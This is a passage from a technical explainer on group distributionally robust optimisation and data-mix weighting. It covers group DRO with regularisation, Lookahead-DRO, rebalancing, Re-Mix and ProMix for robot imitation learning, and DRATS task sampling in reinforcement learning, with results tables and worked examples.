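| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 → 91.8 | 25.0 → 88.3 |
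| MultiNLI | Usual | 82.5 → 82.0 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 → 81.4 | 66.0 → 77.7 |

Regularisation without group DRO greatly reduced accuracy on the worst image groups. When a network can't fit every example, training on the average loss lowers accuracy on the rare groups, whereas group DRO lowers it a little on the common ones. The improvement therefore came from combining group DRO with regularisation, though on Waterbirds group DRO had already gained 17 points with the usual settings. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help, and only early stopping worked.

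Later work has reproduced group DRO's worst-group results on images. In *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), Jeong, Kahng and Kim trained each method five times with a strong penalty. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 39.2% to 85.7% on CelebA and from 23.5% to 84.1% on Waterbirds. Their extension, which gives each group a separate final layer on top of a shared network, reached 89.4% on CelebA and 86.3% on Waterbirds. Its gain over group DRO on Waterbirds is about as large as the variation between runs.

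Even with strong regularisation, small groups lose more accuracy on new examples than large ones. On Waterbirds, the drop from training to new examples was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance to each group's training loss:

adjusted loss = L_g(θ) + C/√n_g

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer has to tune. With C = 2, a group of 56 examples gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.03. The adversary then keeps some weight on the small group even after its training loss has fallen to the level of the others. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA the worst group gained only 1.1 points. With C = 4, the small groups on Waterbirds improved at the expense of the large ones, so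 more isn't always better.

The allowance doesn't change what a small group's examples contain. If a group's 56 photographs show only gulls, the network needs other examples to learn about pelicans, such as the shifted ones that Jo and colleagues use.

### Many tasks at once

The three classification problems have four or six groups each, and all the groups within a problem involve the same job. A multi-task robot may have hundreds of groups that differ in difficulty and affect one another. *Balancing Average and Worst-case Accuracy in Multitask Learning* (Michel, Ruder and Yogatama, 2021) describes several ways group DRO can go wrong in this setting.

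One problem is the waste already described, in which a hard task keeps most of the weight after the policy has stopped improving at it. The adversary also updates the weights from current losses alone, so it doesn't account for how training on one task affects another. If two tasks are similar, practising both may improve the worse one more than practising it alone. If they conflict, the weight may swing back and forth between them.

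Their alternative, Lookahead-DRO, picks the weights that should give the lowest worst-case loss after the next training step. It estimates each task's future loss as

future loss on i ≈ current loss on i − λ × (w₁A_i1 + w₂A_i2 + … + w_mA_im)

Here w_j is the weight on task j and λ is a small step size. A_ij measures how much a step on task j helps task i, and is negative if it does harm. (It is the dot product of the two tasks' gradients.)

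For example, suppose the current losses are 0.8 on task 1 and 0.7 on task 2, and λ is 0.2. Before scaling by λ, putting all the weight on one task lowers its loss by 1 and raises the other task's loss by 0.5. If all the weight goes to task 1, its loss falls to 0.6, but the loss on task 2 rises to 0.8, so the worst loss doesn't improve. With two thirds of the weight on task 1 and one third on task 2, both losses are 0.7.

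When several sets of weights are equally good, the method uses the most even one. If a hard task has stopped improving and the other tasks don't harm one another much, no choice of weights changes the worst loss, so the other tasks all get equal weight and continue to improve. For unrelated tasks, the method chooses the same weights as ordinary group DRO. Computing the gradients of all tasks takes a lot of compute, so Michel and colleagues typically recalculated the A_ij values only every 100 or 1,000 steps.

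Lookahead-DRO was first tested on 20 small image classification tasks. It had about the same worst-task accuracy as group DRO, without group DRO's loss of average accuracy. The differences between methods shrank as the network grew, which suggests that look-ahead mainly helps when the network is small relative to the number of tasks.

A larger experiment trained one language model on about 40 languages, with 55 times as much English text as Yorùbá. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text, and lower is better. Since some languages are harder to predict than others, the table also shows how much higher each perplexity is than that of a specialist model trained only on that language.

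| Training method | Average perplexity | Worst perplexity | Average excess over specialist | Worst excess over specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages in proportion to their data | 48.7 | 135.5 | 358% | 1,171% |
| Equal shares | 23.9 | 48.7 | 128% | 198% |
| Group DRO | 24.5 | 35.1 | 143% | 287% |
| Group DRO after subtracting specialists' losses | 23.9 | 50.7 | 127% | 169% |
| Lookahead-DRO | 23.6 | 55.5 | 126% | 192% |

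As designed, Group DRO produced the lowest worst-language perplexity by a wide margin. But it concentrated on languages that are hard to predict, and the language furthest behind its specialist did worse than with equal shares. Subtracting each specialist's loss before comparing languages corrected this, but required training 39 extra models.

Michel and colleagues present Lookahead-DRO as a way to get most of that benefit with less computation. Its worst excess is 192%, only slightly lower than the 198% with equal shares, and its worst perplexity is higher. Most of the improvement over the original proportions came from giving every language an equal share, which needs no adversary. The comparison may understate what the worst-case methods can do, because the researchers chose the best version of each model by its average loss.

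### Simple rebalancing as a rival

Rebalancing can mean reweighting, which changes how much each example counts in the loss, or resampling, which changes how often training draws it. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with drawing from every group equally often, and tuned regularisation for all the methods. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Data | Average objective | Equal draws from each group | Group DRO |
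|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Rebalancing, which draws equally from each group, achieved most of the gain on the image problems. On MultiNLI it did slightly worse than the average objective and seems to have overweighted the rare group. Rebalancing corrects for a group's size but not its difficulty, whereas group DRO reduces the weight of a small group that turns out to be easy.

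More recent work has found better results for rebalancing. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for testing robustness, reviews earlier studies and reports that resampling and reweighting are competitive on common benchmarks with unbalanced classes or groups. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a weight for every training example and retrains only part of the network with those weights. It reports higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO while using fewer group labels. Its advantage over the simpler method of retraining the network's last layer on balanced data was only one percentage point on average over four datasets.

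*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared three ways of balancing data across groups: discarding examples from large groups, drawing small groups more often, and giving small groups more weight in the loss. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the choice strongly affected worst-group accuracy but barely changed average accuracy, so a developer who monitored only the average would not notice a bad choice. Discarding can also waste most of the data. Cutting every Waterbirds group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, and doing the same to the ten unequal robot tasks described earlier would leave 50 of 154 demonstrations.

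Group DRO and resampling both depend on a good choice of groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that, with either method, some groupings raised worst-group accuracy and others lowered it below the level of ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues had a more encouraging result on CelebA. They replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for the average objective.

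Rebalancing has fewer settings to tune than group DRO, which is an advantage when the rare groups are tiny. For group DRO, a developer has to choose η, the strength of regularisation and perhaps C by checking worst-group performance on held-out data. Sagawa and colleagues could do this reliably on Waterbirds because they had built a held-out set with as many waterbirds on land as on water. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, made the held-out data as unbalanced as the training data, which they consider more realistic, and found that tuning was unreliable because there were too few rare-group examples. With ten held-out attempts at folding shirts, for example, a setting that scores 80% folds only two more shirts than one that scores 60%.

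## Setting the data mix for imitation learning

Developers of general robot policies usually pool demonstrations from many laboratories and many kinds of robot. The best-known public pool, Open X-Embodiment, contains more than 60 datasets and over two million recorded attempts. Developers must decide how often training draws from each dataset. The easiest choice is to draw every recorded moment with the same probability, which gives large datasets more weight. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) does this with about 2.4 million recordings. Other developers set the shares by hand. *SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teams behind Octo and OpenVLA, two openly available policies, tuned theirs by rules of thumb.

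Training on all available data isn't a safe default. In blind tests on real robots, *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) found that success fell to 73.8% when the researchers added data from other real robots to a public pool, and to 72.1% when they added simulated data as well.

*Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) sets the shares automatically with a version of group DRO. Its groups, which roboticists usually call domains, are whole datasets or the scenes within one dataset.

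### Why raw losses mislead

Group DRO moves weight towards the group with the highest loss, so the groups' losses have to be comparable, and with robot demonstrations they usually aren't. Suppose two robots both miss the demonstrated position by 2 centimetres. If one dataset records movements in centimetres and the other in inches, the squared losses are 4 and 0.62, and group DRO moves weight towards the first robot even though both errors are the same size. Differences in speed and range of motion have a similar effect.

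The usual remedy is to rescale the actions. Gaussian normalisation subtracts the mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation. Bounds normalisation scales the full range of values to between −1 and 1, which can leave typical values very small. If a single jerk of 10 centimetres sets the range but nearly all movements are under 1 centimetre, those movements are scaled to below 0.1, and a policy that always predicts zero has a squared loss below 0.01 on each of them.

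Each dataset also needs its own mean and standard deviation for normalization. In *DUO Policy* (2026), which learns from human hand movements as well as robot demonstrations, the hands move in larger steps than the robot, so pooled statistics would squeeze the robot's fine corrections into a narrow band near zero.

Rescaling doesn't help with actions that no policy could predict. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, split the squared loss into two parts:

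loss = policy's error + noise floor

The policy's error is the squared distance between its action and the average action that people took in the same situation. The noise floor is the variation around that average, and it stays the same however good the policy becomes. As in the earlier examples with noisy data, a worst-case objective would concentrate on the dataset with the highest floor. Re-Mix therefore subtracts the loss of a reference model, a policy trained beforehand on the same data:

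excess loss on dataset i = Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(θ_ref)

The excess loss is the new policy's loss minus the reference policy's. The subtraction cancels the noise floor, which is part of both losses, and leaves the difference between the two policies' errors. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) gives an example with two datasets. On the noisy one, both policies have a loss of 0.90. On the learnable one, the new policy has a loss of 0.60 and the reference 0.50. Raw losses would put the weight on the noisy dataset, but the excess losses are 0 and 0.10, so the weight goes to the learnable one.

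To test how much normalisation matters, Hejna and colleagues took part of Bridge V2, a collection of demonstrations with a small arm called WidowX, and replaced the recorded actions with random numbers. They then ran group DRO on this noise and ordinary Bridge data together. With bounds normalisation, the noise received 94.3% of the weight, because the real actions had become so small that their losses were negligible. With Gaussian normalisation, it received 15.8%. They describe the test as plain group DRO, but their explanation mentions a reference model. The Gaussian result makes little sense without one, because random actions should still have a higher raw loss than predictable ones when the data are equally scaled.

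Subtracting the reference policy's loss fails if that policy has memorised its training data. Some Open X-Embodiment datasets have only about 100 demonstrations, and a large policy can learn to reproduce them almost exactly, including the noise. Its loss on them is then close to zero, so subtracting it changes almost nothing. In the example from Sima and colleagues, the noisy dataset's excess loss would be 0.90 instead of 0, and the dataset would still receive the weight.

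### Re-Mix step by step

Re-Mix has four stages:

1. Normalise the actions of each dataset separately, using its own mean and standard deviation, and sort each action value into one of a fixed number of bins.
2. Train a reference model on all the datasets, in proportion to their size. Keep the latest saved version that hasn't overfitted any dataset, which means that its loss on held-out demonstrations is still close to its training loss.
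3. Train a new policy with group DRO on the excess losses, for as many steps as the reference. Record the group weights at every step, average them over the whole run, and discard the policy.
4. Train the final policy in the ordinary way, drawing from each dataset according to its average weight.

The bins in the first stage make the losses more reliable. Suppose people steer around an obstacle to the left (−1) half the time and to the right (+1) otherwise. A policy that outputs one number minimizes its squared loss by predicting 0, which steers into the obstacle and gives a loss of 1. With bins, the policy can assign 50% to each side, which matches how people steer. Bins also limit the effect of faulty recordings. A recorded value of 20 where the policy predicts 0 adds 400 to a squared loss. The loss for bins is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the policy gives to the recorded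 bin, so a probability of 0.1% adds only 6.9.

Hejna and colleagues keep only the weights because models trained directly with robust optimisation often perform worse overall. The final policy can then be a different kind of model. They use a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random ones. Its loss takes too much computation and is too imprecise to guide the weights.

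The reference model is one shared policy trained for the average rather than a specialist for each dataset, which limits what Re-Mix can guarantee. If the reference had the lowest possible average loss on its training mix, no policy could beat it on every dataset, because such a policy would also have a lower average loss. The largest excess loss could therefore never be below zero, and the reference itself would already achieve zero.

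In the earlier two-task example, with losses of x² on A and (x − 1)² on B, a reference trained on 90% A and 10% B has x = 0.1. Any larger x has a positive excess loss on A, and any smaller x has a positive excess loss on B, so the robust solution is also 0.1, the same as ordinary training gave. If the references were specialists, each trained on one task, the robust solution would be 0.5.

In practice, the reference policy's training stops early and it falls short of the best average, so a new policy may be able to beat it on every dataset. Re-Mix also averages the weights over the whole run, so they partly reflect which datasets the new policy was slow to match the reference on. The averaged weights may be a good guide to which datasets need more training, but they don't guarantee a good result on the worst-served dataset.

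### What the learned mix changed

Hejna and colleagues applied Re-Mix to 11 datasets with 350,000 demonstrations, based on the data behind the earlier RT-X policies. The RT-X team had chosen each dataset's share by expert judgement, which gave Hejna and colleagues a second mix for comparison. The table shows six of the 11 datasets.

| Dataset | Share by size | Experts' share | Re-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
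| RT-1 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Bridge | 22.7% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| Toto | 3.4% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| UR5 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Cable Routing | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

Re-Mix halved the share of Kuka, a dataset that a robot collected on its own and that may therefore contain poor movements. It also lowered the share of Cable Routing, which is easy to fit because the gripper never has to open or close. The experts, by contrast, had given several small datasets more weight than their size alone would give them.

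The researchers then trained a policy on each mix and tested it ten times on each of four tasks, two with a WidowX arm and two with a larger Franka arm. Policies trained on the pool alone had failed on these robots, so demonstrations from the researchers' own set-ups made up 5% of every mix.

Re-Mix outperformed the size-proportional mix by 38% on average and the experts' mix by 32%. These are probably relative gains. With a quarter of the data, Re-Mix lost 2.5 points and ended at 82.5%, so it must have started at 85%. A relative gain of 32% would put the experts' mix at about 64% with the full data, which fits its reported drop of over 10 points to 52.5%. Re-Mix's lead over the experts' mix would then be about 20 percentage points, a little more than twice the standard error of the difference with 40 attempts per policy.

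The differences were larger with a quarter of the data. Average success was 82.5% for Re-Mix (33 of 40 attempts), 52.5% for the experts' mix (21) and 37.5% for the size-proportional mix (15). The shares have more influence here because they determine which demonstrations remain, not just how often training draws them. The Re-Mix subset kept 72% of the UR5 data and 12% of the Kuka data, while the experts' subset kept 30% and 24%.

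A simulated experiment gave a similar result. Six people of varying skill had recorded 300 demonstrations of fitting a nut onto a square peg, and Hejna and colleagues treated each person's demonstrations as a group. Re-Mix raised the two best demonstrators' combined share of the training mix from 23% to 43%. With half the data, the Re-Mix policy succeeded in 77 of 100 attempts, compared with 53 for the size-proportional mix. With a quarter of the data, Re-Mix succeeded in 59 and the size-proportional mix in 39.

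Re-Mix made no notable difference on the full Bridge data, which the researchers divided into 32 groups by scene. They suggest that a policy trained on all the data can fit every scene well. If so, this is the harmless case described earlier, in which the shares hardly matter. When they cut Bridge to a quarter of its size, Re-Mix did better than the size-proportional mix.

The precautions against misleading losses were also important. On quarter-size datasets, where the shares matter most, average success fell by over 15% when the reference came from 50,000 steps after the right stopping point, and significantly when the researchers learned the weights without sorting actions into bins.

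These trials tested how well a policy handles a few new situations, such as unfamiliar objects and starting positions. None of them measured worst-domain success, and the researchers don't report success separately for each of the 11 datasets. The choice of test tasks may also have helped Re-Mix. It did particularly well at flipping a bowl, possibly because it had raised the share of Toto, a dataset with similar pouring movements, almost fivefold. All the mixes performed about equally at putting a pen into a cup.

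### When the weights collapse onto one dataset

Toto's larger share may be partly a side effect of its actions being hard to fit. Hejna and colleagues found that these actions form several separate clusters and stay far from a bell curve even after normalisation. They acknowledge that giving a dataset more weight because it is hard to fit isn't necessarily desirable.

The effect was stronger when Kulkarni and colleagues ran Re-Mix on seven of the smaller datasets. Toto made up 31.5% of the data but received 82.6% of the weight in one comparison and 90.5% in another. This is called weight collapse, where nearly all the weight goes to one or a few groups and training largely ignores the rest. In the original experiment, Toto already had about 64% of the weight given to these seven datasets, but three very large datasets made this harder to see. Kulkarni and colleagues trained no policies on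 their weights, so it's unclear how much the collapse would have hurt performance.

Very small weights need checking too. In the Bridge experiment, two toy sinks and a toy kitchen each made up between 0.1% and 0.4% of the data, and Re-Mix gave each of them less than 0.003%. Training would draw those scenes between 46 and 161 times less often than before. A low excess loss can mean that the new policy already does well in a scene, or that the reference did badly there because a scene with 0.1% of the data had little influence on the reference's training. A developer can't tell which from the weights and would have to test the policy in those scenes.

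Other researchers have had less success with Re-Mix. Zhang and colleagues used the published weights to train Octo-small, and got 3.5% higher success on average with their own method, which removes individual moments of poor or repetitive movement. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025) used Re-Mix to decide which new demonstrations to collect for five simulated tasks, grouping them by conditions such as lighting, camera position and table height. With 100 new demonstrations, policies succeeded 47.2% of the time when Re-Mix set the proportions and 55.4% when every condition got the same number. With 20, the figures were 45.0% and 48.1%. Re-Mix wasn't designed to guide data collection. Its excess loss compares two policies on existing demonstrations and doesn't estimate how much new ones would help.

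### A smaller model and an entropy term

Re-Mix trains on the full data twice before training the final policy, once to train a reference model and once to learn the domain weights. ProMix, which Sima and colleagues present in a preprint, does both with small models of 15 million trainable parameters. The model that learns the weights is called a proxy because it stands in for the final policy. Each training step uses 128 examples from every domain, so the loss estimates are as steady for small domains as for large ones.

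This approach assumes that large and small policies need extra practice on the same domains. Sima and colleagues tested this by using the weights to train policies with 15 million, 50 million and 7 billion parameters. At all three sizes, average success was 7.3% to 11.4% higher, in relative terms, than with equal shares.

ProMix saves more computing time when the final policy is larger. It took 11 hours on one graphics processor. By the researchers' count, a search with full-size models would take 192 hours for the 7-billion-parameter policy, but only 16 for the 50-million-parameter one, which they used for most of their comparisons. The 11 hours exclude the runs used to choose ProMix's main setting from five candidates. If each candidate needed its own 8-hour proxy run, the total would be 43 hours.

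That setting, λ, controls the method's protection against weight collapse. Write eᵢ for the excess loss on domain i and qᵢ for its weight. In ProMix the adversary maximises

q₁e₁ + … + q_me_m + λH(q), where H(q) = −(q₁ log q₁ + … + q_m log q_m)

H is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are all equal and zero when one domain has all the weight. For fixed excess losses, the best weights are proportional to exp(eᵢ/λ). With λ = 0.1, the value Sima and colleagues used, a domain whose excess loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times as much weight. With λ = 0.01, it would get about 22,000 times as much. Without the entropy term, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the domain with the highest excess loss.

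The ProMix experiments used about 9,500 real demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment in seven domains, each combining one robot with one kind of task. Both papers call their baseline "uniform", but Re-Mix uses the word for shares in proportion to domain size and ProMix uses it for equal shares. With the 50-million-parameter policy, ProMix raised average success from 68.4% with equal shares to 76.2%, and success in the worst domain from 51.4% to 68.5%. The researchers' reimplementation of Re-Mix reached 74.8% on average and 65.4% in the worst domain. They regard the ProMix and Re-Mix averages as statistically comparable.

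Unlike the Re-Mix trials, these results measure worst-domain success directly, but they still need independent confirmation. The stated protocol of 15 tasks, 20 attempts per task and five training runs requires 7,500 attempts on physical robots for the five mixes in the main comparison, whereas the whole Re-Mix study reports just over 500.

Sima and colleagues also removed the reference model and the entropy term in turn. The last column of the table gives the number of equally weighted domains that would have the same entropy as the final weights.

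| Training mix | Average success | Worst domain | Equivalent number of domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 68.4% | 51.4% | 7 |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% | 3.5 |
| ProMix without the reference model | 72.4% | 54.2% | 2.3 |
| ProMix without the entropy term | 73.8% | 48.7% | 1.4 |

Without the entropy term, the weights collapsed onto one domain within about 25,000 of the 100,000 steps. The average was then 5.4 points higher than with equal shares, so a developer who looked only at the average would have counted this as an improvement, even though the worst domain did worse.

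Removing the reference model leaves group DRO on raw losses plus the entropy term. Even with 50% more training steps, this version lost most of the gain in the worst domain, but it did slightly better than equal shares on both measures. So raw losses did less harm on these seven domains than the test with random actions might suggest.

Re-Mix has no entropy term either, yet its worst domain reached 65.4%, possibly because it averages the weights over the whole run, including the steps before any collapse, while ProMix uses only the last 10,000 steps.

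### Which domains paid for the gain

Sima and colleagues list success rates for five of the seven domains. The other two, wiping tables and handling mugs, are the largest and contain 65% of the demonstrations. If the published average of 68.4 weights all seven domains equally, as the description of the tests suggests, the seven rates add up to 7 × 68.4 = 478.8. The five listed rates add up to 317.8, which leaves 161.0 for the other two, an average of 80.5. The fourth column of the next table gives this derived average for every mix; it doesn't appear in the preprint.

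| Training mix | All seven domains | Five listed domains | Wiping and mugs (derived) | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 64.1% | 59.9% | 74.7% | 47.2% |
| Equal shares | 68.4% | 63.6% | 80.5% | 51.4% |
| Experts' shares | 70.3% | 66.2% | 80.7% | 54.6% |
| Re-Mix | 74.8% | 72.6% | 80.2% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 76.7% | 74.9% | 68.5% |

By this calculation, ProMix raised success in the five listed domains by 13 points on average and lowered it in the other two by about 5.6 points each. Re-Mix raised it in the five by 9 points and barely lowered it in the other two. A user who mostly wants a robot to insert pegs would prefer ProMix to equal shares, since ProMix raised success at that task from 51.4% to 72.3%. One who mostly wants tables wiped and mugs put away might be better off with equal shares or Re-Mix.

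The worst domain also changed. With equal shares, it was peg insertion, at 51.4%. With ProMix, it must be either wiping or mugs, at 68.5%, because all five listed domains are above 72%. The other of the two must be at about 81%. A developer who compared only the lowest figures would not learn that a domain that was probably doing well had become the worst.

ProMix achieved these results without new demonstrations, whereas sampling rare tasks more often barely helped in the earlier ten-task experiment with unequal data. This may be because ProMix's smallest domain has 368 demonstrations, while the rarest task in the ten-task experiment had five.

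The derived figures are also open to doubt. Sampling in proportion to size gives wiping and mugs 65% of the training, compared with 29% under equal shares, so they should do at least as well, but the calculation puts them almost 6 points lower. Repeating so many wiping demonstrations may have done harm, or the published average may not weight the domains equally, in which case the 5.6-point loss is wrong too. Separate success rates for wiping and mugs would settle the question.

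## Giving hard tasks more practice in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own data by attempting tasks, and the developer decides how many attempts each task gets. Developers usually give every task an equal share, but results can still be very unequal because some tasks take much more practice to learn. Suppose fetching takes 1 million attempts to learn, tidying 2 million and folding 9 million. If a developer divides 12 million attempts equally, the policy gets 5 million more than it needs for the two easy tasks and is 5 million short on folding. Dividing the same attempts according to need would have been enough for all three. *T3S* (2026) points out that easy tasks stop improving early in training, so continuing to practise them is inefficient.

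Too little practice on a hard task is easier to fix than a shortage of demonstrations, because every extra attempt in simulation produces new data instead of replaying the same recording. But nobody knows beforehand how much practice each task needs, and the need changes as the policy learns. Corrado and colleagues therefore adjust each task's share of practice during training, using a method they call distributionally robust adaptive task sampling (DRATS).

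### Target returns and return gaps

DRATS starts from a target return for every task and looks for a policy that meets all of them. Write tᵢ for the target on task i and Jᵢ(θ) for the return the policy now gets. The return gap is

gᵢ(θ) = max(tᵢ − Jᵢ(θ), 0)

A task's gap is zero once the policy meets the target for that task, so a surplus on fetching can't make up for a shortfall on folding. Training minimises the largest gap. If no policy can meet every target, this objective spreads the shortfalls as evenly as possible, which assumes that all tasks matter equally.

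Because returns on different tasks have different scales, DRATS divides each gap by the difference between the target and the return of a policy that moves at random. If the target is 4,000 and the returns are 200 for random movement and 2,100 for the policy, the scaled gap is 1,900/3,800 = 0.5. A scaled gap of 1 means the policy does no better than random movement.

### From gaps to shares of practice

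Practising only the task with the largest gap would cause the same switching between tasks that group DRO's gradual weights are meant to reduce. The policy would also stop attempting the other tasks, so the developer would lose reliable estimates of their returns.

Corrado and colleagues therefore limit how far the shares can move from equal practice. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for k tasks with shares qᵢ is

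KL = q₁ log(kq₁) + … + q_k log(kq_k)

It is zero for equal shares and log k when one task gets all the practice. Within any such limit, the shares that maximise the average gap have a form known as a softmax:

qᵢ = exp(ηgᵢ) / (exp(ηg₁) + … + exp(ηg_k))

The number η controls how strongly practice concentrates on large gaps, and 1/η is called the temperature. A looser limit corresponds to a larger η and a lower temperature. In practice, the developer chooses η directly. The formula matches the one for ProMix's weights, with return gaps in place of excess losses and 1/η in place of λ.

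Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw tasks according to the current shares and let the policy attempt them until the batch is full.
2. Average the returns on each task, update the targets if necessary, and compute the gaps.
3. Move the shares part of the way towards the softmax shares, using an exponential update like group DRO's.
4. Raise any share that is below a set minimum, and scale down the others to make room.
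5. Train the policy on the batch with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

Here is one update for the household robot, with invented gaps and equal starting shares. In the main experiments, the step size is half of η, so each new share is proportional to the square root of the old share times the softmax share. The minimum share is a quarter of an equal share, or 8.3% with three tasks.

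| Task | Gap | Softmax share, η = 3 | New share, η = 3 | Softmax share, η = 8 | New share, η = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | 0.1 | 6.9% | 17.0% | 0.2% | 8.3% |
| Tidying | 0.4 | 17.0% | 26.6% | 1.8% | 10.9% |
| Folding | 0.9 | 76.1% | 56.4% | 98.0% | 80.7% |

With η = 8, the softmax gives folding nearly all the practice. Its KL divergence from equal shares is 1.00, compared with 0.41 for η = 3, and the maximum is 1.10. The gradual step and the minimum share both limit the change. Without the minimum, fetching would get 3.5% after the first update and less after the next.

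### Where the targets come from

Ideally, each target would be the highest return that any policy can get on the task. Since this is rarely known, DRATS uses the highest return it has observed so far. But if the policy is stuck at a return of 300 and has never done better, the gap is zero and the task seems to need no practice, even if another policy could get more.

For tasks with a clear test of success, Corrado and colleagues avoid this by starting with the highest conceivable target, the maximum reward per step times the maximum number of steps. This is 5,000 in their robot-arm experiments. If random movement earns no reward, the stuck task then has a gap of about 0.94. Once the policy succeeds in more than half of its attempts, the method changes the target to the highest observed return.

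### What the convergence theorem promises

Corrado and colleagues prove a guarantee for the game between learner and adversary, with the shares of practice as the adversary's weights. It assumes that every gap lies between 0 and some number M. It also assumes that the learner has low regret: for any sequence of shares over T rounds, its total weighted gap exceeds that of the best single policy in hindsight by at most C√T, where C is a constant. With a suitable step size, each task's average gap over the T rounds then exceeds the lowest achievable worst-task gap by at most

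(log k)/η + (G√(2 log k) + C)/√T

where G = M + (1 + max(ηM, log k))/η. To make the total at most ε, the developer sets η to 2 log k/ε and trains for at least 4(G√(2 log k) + C)²/ε² rounds. If M and C are both 1 and ε is 0.1, this takes about 11,400 rounds for 10 tasks and 17,600 for 50, so the number of rounds grows slowly with the number of tasks.

The assumption about the learner is hard to meet. Corrado and colleagues note that online gradient descent satisfies it, and that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, is equivalent to online gradient descent. But the standard regret bound for gradient descent, like group DRO's guarantee, requires convexity, which neural networks generally lack. Most of the experiments also use a different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), because it needs less data. As with group DRO, the guarantee covers only the average over training,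 not the final policy.

The experiments also use much smaller values of η than the theorem requires. For ε = 0.1, η should be about 46 with 10 tasks and 78 with 50, but Corrado and colleagues use 8 and 3. The first term of the bound is then 0.29 for 10 tasks and 1.30 for 50. A normalised gap is usually at most 1, so the bound for 50 tasks is uninformative. DRATS may still work well with 50 tasks, but only experiments can show that.

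### Earlier versions of the idea

Sharma, Hegde and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling*, used almost the same rule to train one policy on several Atari video games. They computed the relative shortfall on each game,

mᵢ = (target score − current score) / target score

and chose the next game with a softmax over the shortfalls. Published scores served as targets. On seven sets of 6 to 21 games, this rule and two variants beat equal sampling by a large margin. What DRATS adds is mainly the derivation from a worst-case objective, the convergence theorem, the minimum share and the way it estimates targets during training.

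DRATS may well be the first method to use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) to allocate practice among tasks in continuous control, where movements are graded instead of chosen from a few fixed moves. Corrado and colleagues describe it more broadly as the first use of DRO in multi-task reinforcement learning for continuous control. That claim is too broad, because Xu and colleagues had already applied DRO to groups of control tasks in 2022, including a simulated running robot. Their method uses DRO to protect against wrong beliefs about which group the current task belongs to, rather than to allocate practice.

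### How the experiments compared schedules

Corrado and colleagues compared DRATS with several other schedules:

- Uniform sampling gives every task an equal chance.
- Learning progress favours tasks whose returns have changed most since the last update.
- Learning potential favours tasks where the policy's own predictions of its return are furthest off.
- Hard first practises a small set of unsolved tasks with the lowest returns, and replaces each one when its return passes a threshold.

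They gave all the methods a minimum share and the same learning algorithm, and trained many policies with each method to average out chance.

They also adjusted every method's training signal separately for each task. Suppose two attempts at task A return 900 and 1,100, and two at task B return 50 and 150. The pooled average is 550, so both attempts at B look bad, and training may discourage the movements that produced the better one. Compared with B's own average of 100, the better attempt looks good. This adjustment improved learning by itself, so a developer could use it without DRATS. *ARS* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by rescaling each task's rewards during training.

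### A small test with and without transfer

The simplest experiment had four tasks, each requiring the policy to reach a gold cell in a grid within 15 steps. The shortest path grew longer from task 1 to task 4. The policy received a reward of 1 at the goal and −0.001 otherwise. Corrado and colleagues trained 50 policies per method with a network shared by all four tasks, and another 50 with a separate network for each task, so that practice at one task couldn't help with another.

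DRATS needed the least practice in both cases. Every method learned faster with the shared network, so practice at one task helped with the others. An easy-first schedule, which moved to the next task at 90% success, was slower than DRATS because it reached task 4 late. Learning progress and learning potential also reached task 4 late. A hard-first schedule was slow because it neglected the easy tasks that would have helped with task 4.

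Many training schedules start with easy tasks on the assumption that they prepare the policy for hard ones. The easy tasks did help here, but the policy didn't have to finish them first. DRATS trained the policy on all four tasks together and gave the hardest ones more attempts.

### Six simulated bodies

In the next experiment, one policy had to control six simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a swimmer, a hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each method had 20 training runs. The methods did about equally well on the first four bodies, so the differences between them came from the ant and the humanoid.

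DRATS was the only method to solve both the ant and humanoid tasks. For the first 50 million steps, it gave the ant between 40% and 70% of the practice. The other methods made no progress on the ant. According to the paper, they gave it about 30% of the practice for most of training, although uniform sampling gives each of the six tasks 17%. Hard first and learning potential solved the humanoid task with shares of 25% to 35%. The humanoid learned more slowly under uniform sampling and learning progress, which gave it at most 17%.

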